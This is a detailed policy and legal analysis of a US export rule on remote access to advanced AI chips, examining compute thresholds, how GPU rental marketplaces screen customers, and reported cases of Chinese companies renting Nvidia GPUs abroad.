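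The party must have this knowledge at the time of the transaction. Export regulations define knowledge much as Commerce's 2024 draft on customer checks did, so deliberately avoiding the facts is no defense. But the standard is much more lenient than the strict liability of sanctions law.

The headquarters test does not depend on the nationality of a company's founders or staff. A Chinese citizen's startup in Toronto is not covered unless it has a parent in a listed country. An American company's subsidiary headquartered in Shanghai might be covered, since BIS lists a company's own headquarters and its parent's as alternatives. An individual who rents in his own name has no headquarters, and the rule's references to companies and entities do not clearly include him.

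"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP, in a single data center or across several "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites that operate as one by pooling resources, sharing work and copying data, and the links can be digital. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together, and whether to keep computing for covered companies separate from the rest.

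BIS is less clear about whether the total is for one customer or for all covered customers together. It refers to computing for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in others. If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 100 H100s in the same data center, each is far below the threshold, but together they exceed it. A cautious data center operator would count their computing power together.

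The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a foreign data center begins to supply computing above the threshold to covered companies after receiving the chips, BIS treats this as a new end use that needs a license. The data center's owner, its operator or another party making the transfer may be responsible for getting that license. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if the current holder of the chips was not involved in the original export, so a host who bought used GPUs could be subject to it.

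Under the de minimis provisions, a foreign product with only a small share of controlled American parts is often exempt from US export rules. BIS has also removed this exemption when a party knows of a prohibited use under § 744.24, so building American chips into a foreign-made server does not free them from the control.

Data centers that were already supplying covered companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that don't "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but it may matter little to someone with a few used servers and no plans to buy more.

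BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption depends on what customers run, which a seller of raw computing power may not know. A customer could use the same GPUs to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night.

BIS says it will review license applications case by case. A covered company may have a better chance of getting a license to rent advanced chips than to buy them, since the agency still presumes that it will refuse many sales to the same companies. The rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers and find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. This inquiry is wider than the headquarters test.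 A French company with a large Chinese shareholder might not be a covered company, but a seller would need to know about the shareholder to be confident of that.

The rule also affects where hosts can get GPUs. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries, now requires a license because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. A Malaysian who wants to buy one server of H100s and list it on a marketplace has no such exemption, even if every customer is American.

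### How many chips the threshold allows

TPP is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. The result is much the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip works about twice as fast on them. The formula uses the speed for ordinary calculations, not the higher figures that manufacturers advertise for data containing many zeros.

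Dividing 12,000,000 by a chip's TPP gives the number of those chips that a data center can supply to covered companies without crossing the threshold. The figures below are based on Nvidia's published speeds.

| GPU | TPP per GPU | Smallest number above the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 5,285 | 2,271 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200 (Blackwell), each GPU | 40,000 | 301 |

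Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks of 72 GPUs. Four racks stay just under the threshold and a fifth crosses it.

The limit is far lower than the one in the 2024 draft on reporting large training runs, which would have applied only to clusters with the peak speed of roughly 100,000 H100s. The limit is still far above what a typical marketplace renter uses. Some hosts have 758 H100s, but they run commercial data centers rather than spare machines at home.

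TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental does not appear to matter. A Chinese company would exceed the threshold by renting 800 H100s in one data center for a weekend (38,400 GPU-hours), but not by renting 700 for three years (more than 18 million GPU-hours). Egan and Heim's scheme for large customers would have avoided this by counting total operations. A limit on speed is easier for chip sellers to apply, because they can compare the size of an order with the threshold before the data center has run anything.

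### Eight hundred GPUs from a hundred hosts

Suppose an AI company in Hangzhou rents 800 H100s through a marketplace. The GPUs belong to 100 hosts in Poland, Canada and Japan, each with one eight-GPU server. The 800 GPUs have a combined TPP of 12,665,600, about 5 percent above the threshold. Each host supplies 126,656, about 1 percent of the threshold.

If a single Polish data center were supplying all 800, the rule would clearly apply to it. The rule adds up computing by data center, not by customer, so a hundred unconnected sellers can together supply a covered company with more than 12,000,000 TPP without any of them exceeding the threshold. The Hangzhou company's deals with these sellers need no license unless BIS can treat their machines as one data center or as linked data centers.

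A server in a spare bedroom is not a data center in the usual sense, but many hosts keep their servers in colocation facilities, which rent space, power and cooling to many owners. If all 100 hosts used the same facility, it would, on one reading, be a single data center supplying 800 GPUs. The building's manager may not know who uses them, and each host would know only about its own eight. BIS could instead treat each host's equipment as a separate data center, which seems more natural because the hosts make their own decisions about customers. However, an owner could then easily avoid the threshold by dividing a large installation among several companies.

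The argument that a marketplace links its hosts is weaker for a listings site. Vast.ai gives machines from many owners a shared search page and billing system, but these do not make the machines share resources or copy data among themselves. Akash's blockchain program likewise matches orders with hosts and leaves the hosts' machines unconnected. On a natural reading, neither service links its hosts.

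In some marketplaces, an operator might also sell a cluster assembled from several hosts' machines, connect them over a private network, and move a customer's work to another host when one fails. That comes close to balancing workloads across facilities as a unified whole. The definition includes digital links, so the distance between the hosts would not be a defense. The case for counting hosts together is stronger when the marketplace feels more like a single cloud to its customers.

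The Hangzhou company could also link the 800 GPUs itself with its own software. The definition does not obviously depend on who does the linking, but the hosts would have no part in it and probably could not detect it. Even if BIS decided that the facilities were linked, it would have trouble proving that any host knew.

Only the renter is sure to know both how many GPUs it is renting and where it is headquartered. The host sees only that its machine is in use and that the marketplace is paying for it. The operator can add up the 800 GPUs if they are all on one account, but with only an email address it cannot tell that the account belongs to a company in Hangzhou. If the company opens 100 accounts, the operator may not see the total either. On Akash, anyone can add up the leases held by one wallet address, but the address does not show where its owner is headquartered.

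BIS could argue that an operator that collects only email addresses is avoiding the facts. The argument would be strongest if the operator had other clues, such as a company email domain or a sales conversation about hundreds of GPUs. Without such clues, failing to ask may not count as deliberate avoidance, especially if most customers are hobbyists. The due diligence requirement might close this gap for data centers, but a host with eight GPUs could reply that it is far below the threshold and so has nothing to investigate.

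Even if the operator knows everything, the rule applies only if it has made an export, reexport or transfer. Export regulations have long defined an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. The hosts own the chips and decide whether to list them, so they look more like the parties making any transfer than the operator does. BIS could argue that an operator that assigns customers to machines is the "other party making the transfer" in BIS's description. It could also accuse the operator of aiding a violation, which the regulations prohibit separately, but it would then have to identify that violation.

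The better reading of the rule is that the data center remains the user of the chips when the Hangzhou company rents them, and that supplying a large volume of computing power to covered companies changes what the data center uses the chips for. BIS already required a license to transfer any number of advanced chips to Chinese companies. If each rental made the customer a new end user, and so counted as a transfer, that requirement would have covered the rental of a single GPU, and BIS would have had little need for a threshold of 12,000,000.

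The answer would also be different for American hosts. BIS applies the control to data centers "wherever located" but describes its target as overseas data centers, and the usual definition of a transfer covers only changes within a foreign country. Someone who buys GPUs in Ohio and keeps them there does not export, reexport or transfer them in this sense. If that definition governs, an American data center could rent 800 H100s to the Hangzhou company without a license under § 744.24. Sanctions law and the Entity List could still restrict the rental, depending on who the company is. The Remote Access Security Act, as the House passed it, would give BIS a clearer basis for controlling remote access to chips that never leave the country.

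Splitting a rental among a hundred hosts is an extreme case with a technical drawback, since machines at different sites exchange data slowly. Marketplaces create a simpler problem when one host is large. If the Hangzhou company rents 800 H100s from a single Polish data center through a marketplace, the rental plainly exceeds the threshold. But the host may know only that a marketplace account is using its machines, and the marketplace operator may know only an email address. A direct sale of that size would normally involve a contract with a named company.

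### Whether BIS had the power

The Export Control Reform Act allows BIS to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and BIS has long required licenses for otherwise uncontrolled goods when an exporter knows they are for nuclear weapons or missiles. Requiring a license for chips bound for a data center that will serve Chinese AI companies follows the same pattern. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which is a reasonable description for new shipments.

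BIS has a weaker case when a data center already has the chips. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company replaces a Japanese customer with a Chinese one. The chips stay in the same rack under the same owner and may run the same kind of program. BIS has to show that their end use has changed, even though the owner has been renting out computing all along. The owner could point to the 2009 opinion that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the regulations. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule substantially narrows that opinion but does not entirely overturn it.

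The owner could also cite the Remote Access Security Act, arguing that the House would not have needed to pass a bill giving BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. But courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress has not enacted, and the House may have wanted to settle an uncertain question or to cover rentals that existing law does not reach, such as those in American data centers.

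Getting a court to decide what "transfer" means would be difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal regulations. A challenger would probably have to argue that BIS acted wholly outside its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it misread the law or explained itself badly. A foreign cloud company that depends on American chips also has a practical reason not to sue, because BIS licenses those chips. If a court did rule on the question, it would not have to accept BIS's interpretation, because the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference to agencies in 2024.

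Morrison Foerster also describes BIS's statements on the legal status of earlier data center deployments for Chinese customers as "significant but contestable". Companies made those deals while BIS's published position was that renting was not an export, and as recently as May 2026 BIS told data center operators that its new guidance did not require them to stop using their chips. The companies have a strong complaint if the agency now treats the deals as suspect. The firm says companies should consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

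The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This alone probably does not make the rule unlawful, because BIS issued it under its own authority. But it may make the rule's unclear terms harder to clarify, since the officials who will answer exporters' questions about linked data centers did not draft the definition.

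## Which marketplaces screen their customers

Marketplaces largely decide for themselves what to ask a new renter. Vast.ai requires a verified email address and a prepaid balance, whereas Dispersed (2026), the general computing service of the crypto network Render, requires every renter to give a legal name, nationality and home address. Many sellers rely on a clause in which renters promise they are not under sanctions. The clause usually excludes customers in Iran and North Korea but not in China, although Chinese companies are the main target of the US rule on remote access.

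### What renters promise

RunPod rents out GPUs from data centers and outside hosts. *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*, a page on ConductAtlas, which archives companies' online terms, reproduces RunPod's sanctions clause as it stood in July 2026. Renters must state that neither they nor anyone who owns or controls them is on a US sanctions or export-control list. They must also state that they are not in, or owned or controlled by anyone living in, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Crimea, or the parts of Ukraine that Russia calls the Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics. The clause separately excludes the government of Venezuela. Renters accept responsibility if their statements are false, and RunPod can then close their accounts.

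Lium's *Export Control and Sanctions Policy* excludes the same seven places. Lium is a "subnet" of Bittensor, a blockchain network on which participants earn tokens for supplying a particular service, in this case GPUs. The policy also bars anyone on the Entity List or on British and European lists of restricted parties, and any company at least half owned by listed parties. Renters may not pass Lium's computing power on to any of these parties.

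Akash's *Terms of Service* (2026) for Homenode, a program that lets people rent out gaming GPUs from home, names the same seven places. The contract is with Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash's websites, and the host makes the promise.

A Chinese AI company that is not on any list and has no sanctioned owner could truthfully make all these promises. The standard clause does not cover where the renter or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, which is what matters under the November rule. A company on the Entity List could not truthfully accept RunPod's or Lium's terms, but many Chinese developers are not on that list.

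The clauses are also stricter than the law for some people. Lium bars nationals of embargoed countries as well as residents, so an Iranian student who has lived in Toronto for ten years is not allowed to rent a GPU on Lium. US sanctions on Iran generally depend on where a person lives, and would usually allow the rental. The Lium, RunPod and Homenode terms still name Syria, although President Trump ended the main US sanctions program against it in June 2025. Some export restrictions on Syria outlasted that program, so keeping the name may be deliberate caution. Dispersed's terms cite an EU export regulation that the EU replaced in 2021, which looks more like an oversight.

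Conventional clouds use similar clauses. Customers of GMI Cloud, a GPU cloud company, promise under its *Sanctions and Export Control Compliance Policy* (2026) that neither they nor their end users are under sanctions or in a sanctioned country. SF Compute, which runs a marketplace for time on GPU clusters, makes lawful use a condition of service and offers the marketplace "only as permitted by" US export, sanctions and arms-traffic regulations.

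A customer's promise to follow the restrictions alerts honest customers who did not know about them, and it gives the seller grounds to end a rental without arguing about the reason. RunPod's terms also require customers to cover claims that third parties bring because of their use of the service, according to ConductAtlas. But a promise does not help the seller recognize a customer who lies, and because civil liability for sanctions violations is strict, being lied to would not by itself protect the seller from a penalty.

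### What sellers check

Of these marketplaces, Dispersed has the terms closest to the identity checks the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. The Render Network Foundation, a Cayman Islands organization that represents the network, requires each user to provide a full legal name, email address, nationality and residential address. It may also request identity documents, proof of address or company registration papers, and can suspend users who do not provide them.

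The foundation has "sole discretion" over whether to ask for those documents. The terms do not require it to check every renter's answers, or to ask for proof once a renter reaches a set level of spending or number of GPUs. Dispersed can ask for a company's registration papers, but unlike Commerce's draft, its terms do not require the names of owners. In the example of a Singapore company with a parent in Beijing, the employee who opens the account could give a real name, Singaporean nationality and a Singapore address, and none of these answers would reveal the parent.

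Lium records the network origin of every registration and reviews accounts that show signs of access from an excluded place. If it finds a violation, it ends the rental and closes the account. It also counts on Stripe, which processes its card payments, to refuse service in embargoed countries. These checks don't depend on the renter's honesty. But a review after registration may come too late to stop a short rental, and a network address is weak evidence of who is using it.

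Lium has a rule about who owns its customers, but none of the measures it lists would reveal a customer's owner. The company writes that its checks ensure its computing is "never accessible to anyone in a restricted area", which checks of this kind cannot guarantee.

Privacy policies can make a seller seem to know more about its customers than it does. A company needs to mention anything it might ever collect, so the policy does not show what a renter must provide. Vast.ai's *Privacy Policy* lists gender, age and hometown among the details the company may request, but users do not have to supply them. A 2024 version of the *Privacy Policy* of io.net, a token-based network that pools GPUs from many owners, lists names, mailing addresses, phone numbers and job titles as information the company "may collect".

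Mainstream clouds often accept modest evidence of identity as well. Vultr, which runs its own cloud, tells customers that a valid payment method "verifies your identity" and protects the company against fraud, spam and automated abuse. Accepted methods include bank cards, PayPal, the Chinese payment service Alipay, and cryptocurrency through BitPay. A new customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS) provides an email address, a payment card and a phone number, and AWS confirms the number with a code. By comparison, a bank opening a business account would normally want to see documents and know who owns the company.

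The difference between mainstream clouds and marketplaces tends to grow with the size of the order. New AWS accounts usually cannot start the company's most powerful GPU machines until AWS approves a request for a higher limit, which gives an employee or an automated system a reason to look at the customer again. Some marketplaces also require customers to get in touch for larger orders. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Vast.ai*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Vast.ai provides clusters only on request. A conversation about a cluster could reveal who the customer is only if someone asks.

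The table compares the services. The dates are those of the documents, and "seven places" means the seven listed in RunPod's clause. A dash means the information is missing, so the service may still have a rule.

| Service | What renters provide | Places excluded by name | Sanctions and export terms | Payment | Checks on hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai (privacy notice June 2025, other pages undated) | Verified email address | — | — | Card or cryptocurrency | Identity check; business checks for certified data centers |
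| RunPod (July 2026) | Name, email address, billing details | Seven places | Renter promises not to be listed or controlled by a listed party | — | — |
| SF Compute (undated) | — | — | Service available only as US rules permit | Paid before delivery | — |
| Akash (Homenode terms February 2026, other pages undated) | Funded wallet, or card through Console | Seven places, for home hosts | Home hosts promise not to be sanctioned | Tokens or card | Home hosts give a name, email address and wallet; audits are optional |
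| Dispersed (May 2026) | Legal name, email address, nationality, home address; documents on request | None | Renter agrees to obey sanctions and export laws | Card, gift card or similar | "Reasonable efforts" at identity and background checks |
| Lium (undated) | Network origin, recorded at registration | Seven places | Bars listed parties and companies they own by half or more | Card, through Stripe | Location inferred from network address |
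| Vultr (undated) | Valid payment method | — | — | Card, PayPal, Alipay or cryptocurrency | Not a marketplace |
| GMI Cloud (March 2026) | — | — | Customer promises not to be sanctioned | — | Not a marketplace |
| AWS | Email address, phone number, payment card | — | — | Card at sign-up | Not a marketplace |

All the dated documents are older than the November rule, so some companies may since have changed their terms or tightened their practices. Bitdeer, for example, blocked connections from D:5 countries in December.

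### Why checks on hosts are more common

Anyone may apply to host GPUs on Vast.ai, but new hosts must verify their identity, according to its page *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*. Its sign-up guide for renters includes no identity check. Data centers that want the company's "blue label" go through know-your-customer vetting, validation of the business, and a review of their security certifications, according to Vast.ai's *For Neoclouds*. Fewer than 10 percent of hosts have the label, which brings a more prominent listing and higher prices.

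Marketplaces have commercial reasons to screen hosts first. A dishonest host could steal a customer's data or collect money for a machine that doesn't work, and either would drive customers away. The marketplace also has to pay hosts, so it needs to know where to send the money. A dishonest renter can cause trouble too, but one who has paid in advance poses little financial risk to the marketplace.

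Dispersed's terms commit the Render Network Foundation to reasonable efforts to check every host's identity and background before admitting them. But an earlier clause warns renters that nobody is asserting that such checks have taken place, and that some hosts may be "bad actors". The two clauses could be read together to mean that the foundation will try to check hosts but renters may not rely on it. The warning matters more to someone choosing where to put confidential data.

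Even perfect checks on hosts would not reveal whether a restricted company was renting from them. A marketplace that verifies its hosts but ignores its renters' addresses makes the same mistake that led to BitPay's 2021 sanctions settlement. BitPay had screened its merchants but not their buyers.

### Blocking a website and blocking a protocol

A company that runs its own service can refuse connections from specific countries. Jetstream2, a cloud for American academic researchers, does not accept connections from internet addresses in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or Crimea. The block applies regardless of what users have promised.

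Services that describe themselves as decentralized may still be able to screen customers. According to OctaSpace's *Terms & Conditions*, no single party owns the network's hardware, but OctaSpace or others acting for it run functions such as the website, the matching engine, billing and dispute handling. OctaSpace could therefore refuse a renter at the website, or decline to match or bill them.

Customers are harder to block on Akash. Overclock Labs could close the Console website to a particular country or require identity documents from its users, but the blockchain program would still accept orders from wallets because it does not check where renters are. Hosts could set their own conditions, but if one refused an order, others could still take it.

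Checks at the website would still affect people who prefer to pay by card rather than cryptocurrency, a group Akash has tried to attract. When Akash announced card payments, it also offered new Console users $10 in free credit with no payment method required. Under Commerce's 2024 draft, an American company making that offer to foreigners would have had to identify them first.

A company that controls a website therefore has some influence over who uses the network, and how much depends on how many renters come through the site. A rule aimed at websites could cover most ordinary customers, but people could still avoid it by dealing with the protocol directly.

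### Selling compliance and selling independence

Business customers push marketplaces toward compliance, but they do more to encourage checks on hosts than on renters. Vast.ai tells data centers that enterprise customers filter for certified hosts, and cites the higher prices these hosts can charge as a reason to join. These customers mostly want to know who holds their data. They gain little from knowing that the marketplace has checked other renters, and they may dislike the extra paperwork when it checks them.

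Providers have other reasons to check renters. Chip sellers have reportedly threatened to cut off neoclouds that rent to Chinese firms, and card processors must themselves follow sanctions law. Providers also want to prevent fraud, which Vultr cites in explaining its payment requirement. Fraud checks are mainly meant to establish that customers are real people who will pay, so a large Chinese AI company could pass them.

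Offering fast sign-up gives sellers a reason to screen less. Spheron, which sells GPU capacity from data centers in several regions, advertises that customers can be "live in under two minutes". But in a July blog post, *GPU Export Controls 2026*, Spheron advises customers to ask any cloud company how it vets them and whether the process depends on their location. Spheron argues that sellers will apply one screening process to everyone because separate processes for different countries cost more. If so, customers in Germany would have to fill out forms introduced because of a dispute over chips for China.

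That is plausible, but Spheron gives no figures for the cost of screening. The largest numbers in its argument are the US government's 15 and 25 percent shares of certain chip sales to China, which don't measure the cost of identity checks. Spheron also has a commercial interest in the argument, because it promotes its spread of data centers as a way to ensure that "no single jurisdiction's policy shift becomes your outage".

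Aethir made independence from governments a much larger part of its pitch in February 2026. It advertised that its network could "circumvent GPU export controls" and told businesses to stop relying on "centralized hyperscalers subject to GPU export controls" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). It promised access to high-performance GPUs "regardless of location", listed "no dependency on a single country or regulator" as an advantage, and called the result "compute sovereignty".

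Aethir argues that a company in a country that cannot easily import Nvidia's best chips can rent them from hosts elsewhere. Aethir connects the company to the nearest available ones and can move the work to another country if the rules change. This was a reasonable thing to sell in February, when the US government did not treat renting as an export. It could have attracted startups that export controls had never targeted, such as a company in India facing long delays for hardware.

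The claim of independence was too strong even then. Aethir advertises thousands of H100s, H200s and B200s, and whether its hosts can buy more depends on American export policy. Aethir also says it complies with local regulations, but US export rules apply to American chips abroad, so a host can obey every law of its own country and still violate US rules.

Aethir's post does not mention customer checks, so it is unclear whether Aethir would turn away a restricted company. Its scale suggests that it could, since it reports more than 150 clients and partners, few enough for its staff to know each one. Vast.ai, by comparison, reports more than 120,000 users. A network that sells mainly to businesses may know a good deal about its customers even if it advertises freedom from regulators.

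Not all token-based networks advertise this way. Lium emphasizes how strictly it excludes restricted users, and Dispersed asks renters for more personal details than Vast.ai, an ordinary American company, requires. Using a blockchain or token therefore does not by itself determine how much information a service collects about its customers.

### Stated rules and applied rules

A written policy is weak evidence of what happens when a prohibited customer signs up. Lium's policy does not give the number of accounts the company has reviewed or closed. Dispersed's terms do not show how often the foundation requests documents or whether it has ever rejected anyone. Either service could be much stricter or much more lenient than its documents suggest.

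Independent reviewers of GPU clouds usually don't test customer screening. Nanos and colleagues rented a machine through Vast.ai and received one in the Czech Republic. They could only guess at its owner by looking up its internet address. They examined how the machine connected and how reliable the service was, so their test cannot show whether Vast.ai would have refused a sanctioned renter.

A study published in 2012 tested customer screening in another industry, the firms that set up companies for clients. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 of these firms around the world. International standards called for the firms to identify the people behind a new company. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification. Firms in reputed tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries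 such as the United States.

A similar study of GPU marketplaces could compare what sellers ask of customers who appear to pose different levels of risk. It would be harder to design, because much of the screening may happen automatically, or only after a customer has started using the machines. Researchers would also need legal advice before posing as a sanctioned customer.

Regulators could get some of the same information by requiring annual reports like those in Commerce's 2024 draft. Otherwise, a marketplace can publish a strict policy and never disclose how many people it has turned away.

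## Known cases of restricted users renting GPUs

Most of what the public knows about restricted renters comes from journalists. The clearest case on a crypto-based platform dates from 2024, when a broker described supplying Nvidia H100s to a company in Beijing. Chinese companies have since rented far more GPUs through ordinary contracts with data centers abroad. Until November 2026, US law generally allowed both routes for customers who were not under sanctions.

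### Three hundred servers in Brisbane

Raffaele Huang reported the 2024 case in The Wall Street Journal, and Law in Action's *US-China Locked in Perpetual Cat and Mouse Game* excerpts the story. Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for AI servers containing H100s. In June 2024 his company put more than 300 of these servers in a data center in Brisbane, Australia. Three weeks later they were running AI workloads for the Beijing company.

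Huang counted servers rather than GPUs. H100 servers commonly hold eight GPUs each, as did the 300 that a Chinese electric appliance company ordered for $120 million, according to Liu in *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*. At eight GPUs per server, Aw's installation had at least 2,400 GPUs.

The platforms that Aw and others used worked much like Akash, with pseudonymous contracts on a public ledger and payment in cryptocurrency. Aw said that even he might not know who the buyer was. He and others said that Chinese AI companies often bought through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere, so a seller that asked for a name might have been given that of a Singaporean subsidiary. But somebody knew enough about the Brisbane customer to tell Huang that it was in Beijing. A customer that uses 300 servers is probably hard to keep anonymous, even when it pays in cryptocurrency.

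Lawyers familiar with US sanctions told the Journal that the buyers, sellers and middlemen were breaking no laws. Aw gave a weaker defense of his next project, a cluster of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. *China Gains Secret Access To Nvdia Microchips By Renting Computers* (Shedlock, 2024) quotes him as saying, "Legally speaking, they are Singapore companies." Even with Singapore registration, such a company would have needed a license to buy the chips, so the deal was legal only because it was renting them.

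Chinese companies therefore did not need a pseudonymous platform to stay within the law. Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China* reported that some were renting Nvidia-powered servers from Google and Microsoft. The Journal explained that the big clouds' customer checks might make it difficult for some Chinese customers to get the most advanced computing power. Demand seems to have grown after Washington tightened its chip controls in late 2023. Asia Business Daily's *China's AI Chip Import Blockade Solution* quotes Aw as saying that many more Chinese customers had come to the platform since the end of that year, and that they often asked whether its data centers had Nvidia chips.

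The Journal also mentioned io.net, which then had more than 40,000 chips in its network. In its user guide, io.net advertised that it imposed no know-your-customer restrictions and that users could set up a cluster in under 90 seconds. This is good evidence that a restricted company could have signed up, but not that one did.

Aw's servers were all in one Brisbane building and belonged to one company, as in a small conventional cloud, although the Journal called this kind of service "decentralized" because it sells scattered computing power. The platform handled contracts and payments without names. The November rule could apply to such a site today, since 2,400 H100s have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 38 million, more than three times the threshold. But a supplier with a pseudonymous contract may not have the knowledge that the rule requires.

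### Leases by Chinese companies abroad

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, rented about as many GPUs as Aw's customer but signed the contract in its own name. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that the chips went from Nvidia to Aivres, an American company that builds AI servers, and then to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat. Indosat bought 32 racks of 72 GPUs, or 2,304 in all, for about $100 million, only after Aivres had found it a customer. The racks were in Jakarta by October 2025.

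Lawyers judged the arrangement legal. INF Tech, Indosat and Fudan University, whose representatives reportedly joined the negotiations, were not on the Entity List. INF Tech said it did no military research. Indosat's chief executive said all foreign customers, whether American or Chinese, were subject to the same regulation.

Tom's Hardware argues that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have prevented the deal. Thea Kendler, a former Commerce Department export official, was more cautious. She said in The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025) that foreign buyers would have had to accept national-security conditions, which could have included a ban on Chinese companies using the chips.

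Kendler was commenting on a case from March 2025, in which four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, where their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. They carried 80 terabytes of data on 60 hard drives because sending it over a network might have taken months. *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, adds that colleagues had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and testing the training program, since fixing mistakes would be hard once the drives had left China. The engineers planned to take home only the trained model, a few hundred gigabytes. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

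Larger companies rented more GPUs. According to Huxiu, a foreign subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, began renting 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs in northern Norway from a European cloud company in May 2025. The order supplied about three-quarters of the cloud company's revenue for the year. ByteDance later worked with a Malaysian company, Aolani Cloud, on a cluster of about 36,000 B200s that would cost more than $2.5 billion, according to a Particle.news summary of *WSJ* reporting. Aolani owned only about $100 million of hardware at the time. Aolani and Nvidia both said the arrangement complied with US export rules. The cluster would have more than 100 times the TPP that now triggers the license requirement.

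In Japan, the data center company Datasection committed most of its first 15,000 chips to Tencent for three years, according to the news page of the crypto exchange MEXC, which is a weak source. A Datasection executive, citing confidentiality, would confirm only a "major customer".

The American think tank IFP estimated that by the end of 2026 Chinese companies would be able to use computing power abroad equal to about a million H100s, roughly 75 percent of it in Southeast Asia. Aw's 2,400 GPUs would be about a quarter of one percent of the total. Big leases suit developers of large models because training works best on many identical GPUs with fast connections between them. Even so, insiders found renting Blackwell chips abroad costly and awkward, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*.

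Most of these renters were restricted only in that they could not buy the same chips. A stricter example is iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that has been on the Entity List since 2019. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that it was renting Nvidia A100s. *Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get US Chips* described the same route around that time. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* describes a "meaningful number" of H100s for rent on Chinese clouds and marketplaces, after bad actors had re-exported them from countries without restrictions. Those chips were contraband, even if renting them was not itself an offense.

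### Kimi K3 and the August 2026 review

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Six days later Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of training on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get around US export controls. He also accused it of copying an Anthropic model's abilities by training on its outputs. Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, which republishes an article from the Chinese magazine Caijing, gives this account.

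The enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began a review within days. According to a Bloomberg report relayed in *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), officials were listing the countries from which black markets sent restricted chips into China and, separately, those where Chinese firms used chips remotely. The second list was an odd task for enforcement officers because remote use was generally legal. Kratsios had not coordinated his accusation with the Commerce Department, which had earlier shelved a draft rule on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

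What Kratsios alleged would therefore have been a violation only if it involved more than an ordinary rental. Caijing lists three possibilities under the rules at the time: the renter was on a US restricted list, a shell company deceived the provider about who controlled it, or someone smuggled the chips into China. Renting to a company under Treasury sanctions was a violation, because those sanctions forbid services as well as goods. It is doubtful that renting to a company only on the Entity List was one, because that list restricts exports and BIS had long said that renting was not an export. If Moonshot simply rented the Thai cluster under its own name, the law did not cover what Kratsios described.

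The second possibility matters most for marketplaces. A renter who lies to a cloud company about its ownership can be charged with conspiracy or making false statements. A renter using a marketplace that asks no questions has no need to lie, which leaves prosecutors with less evidence.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Most reporting on overseas GPU rental is about Chinese companies, although US sanctions on Russia, Iran and North Korea are much broader than those on China. Zuhair's *Russia Is Reportedly Getting Access To NVIDIA's High-End AI Chips* mentions rental services as one way around controls, but the case it describes involves hardware that reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

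Sanctioned groups have rented ordinary servers. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a North Korean, Rim Jong Hyok, over ransomware attacks on American hospitals. They alleged that his group, which works for North Korean military intelligence, leased servers with ransom money and used those servers to break into defense companies and government agencies. The servers were a small expense, and the sellers presumably did not know who the customer was. A group that can do this could probably rent a few GPUs the same way, though the indictment is not evidence that this one did.

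Companies often block a whole country, including residents who are not under sanctions themselves, because that is cheaper than working out which customers and uses the law allows. In 2019 GitHub, the code-hosting site, restricted the accounts of developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea. It restored full service in Iran in 2021 after obtaining a license from the Treasury Department. AWS stopped accepting new customers based in Russia and Belarus in March 2022, which went beyond what sanctions required.

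A student in Tehran who gets around such a block to rent one GPU would look much the same in a marketplace's records as an agent of the Iranian government, because both may appear as an email address or wallet and a misleading network location. A count of connections from embargoed countries would therefore be a poor measure of how much computing power sanctioned bodies obtain.

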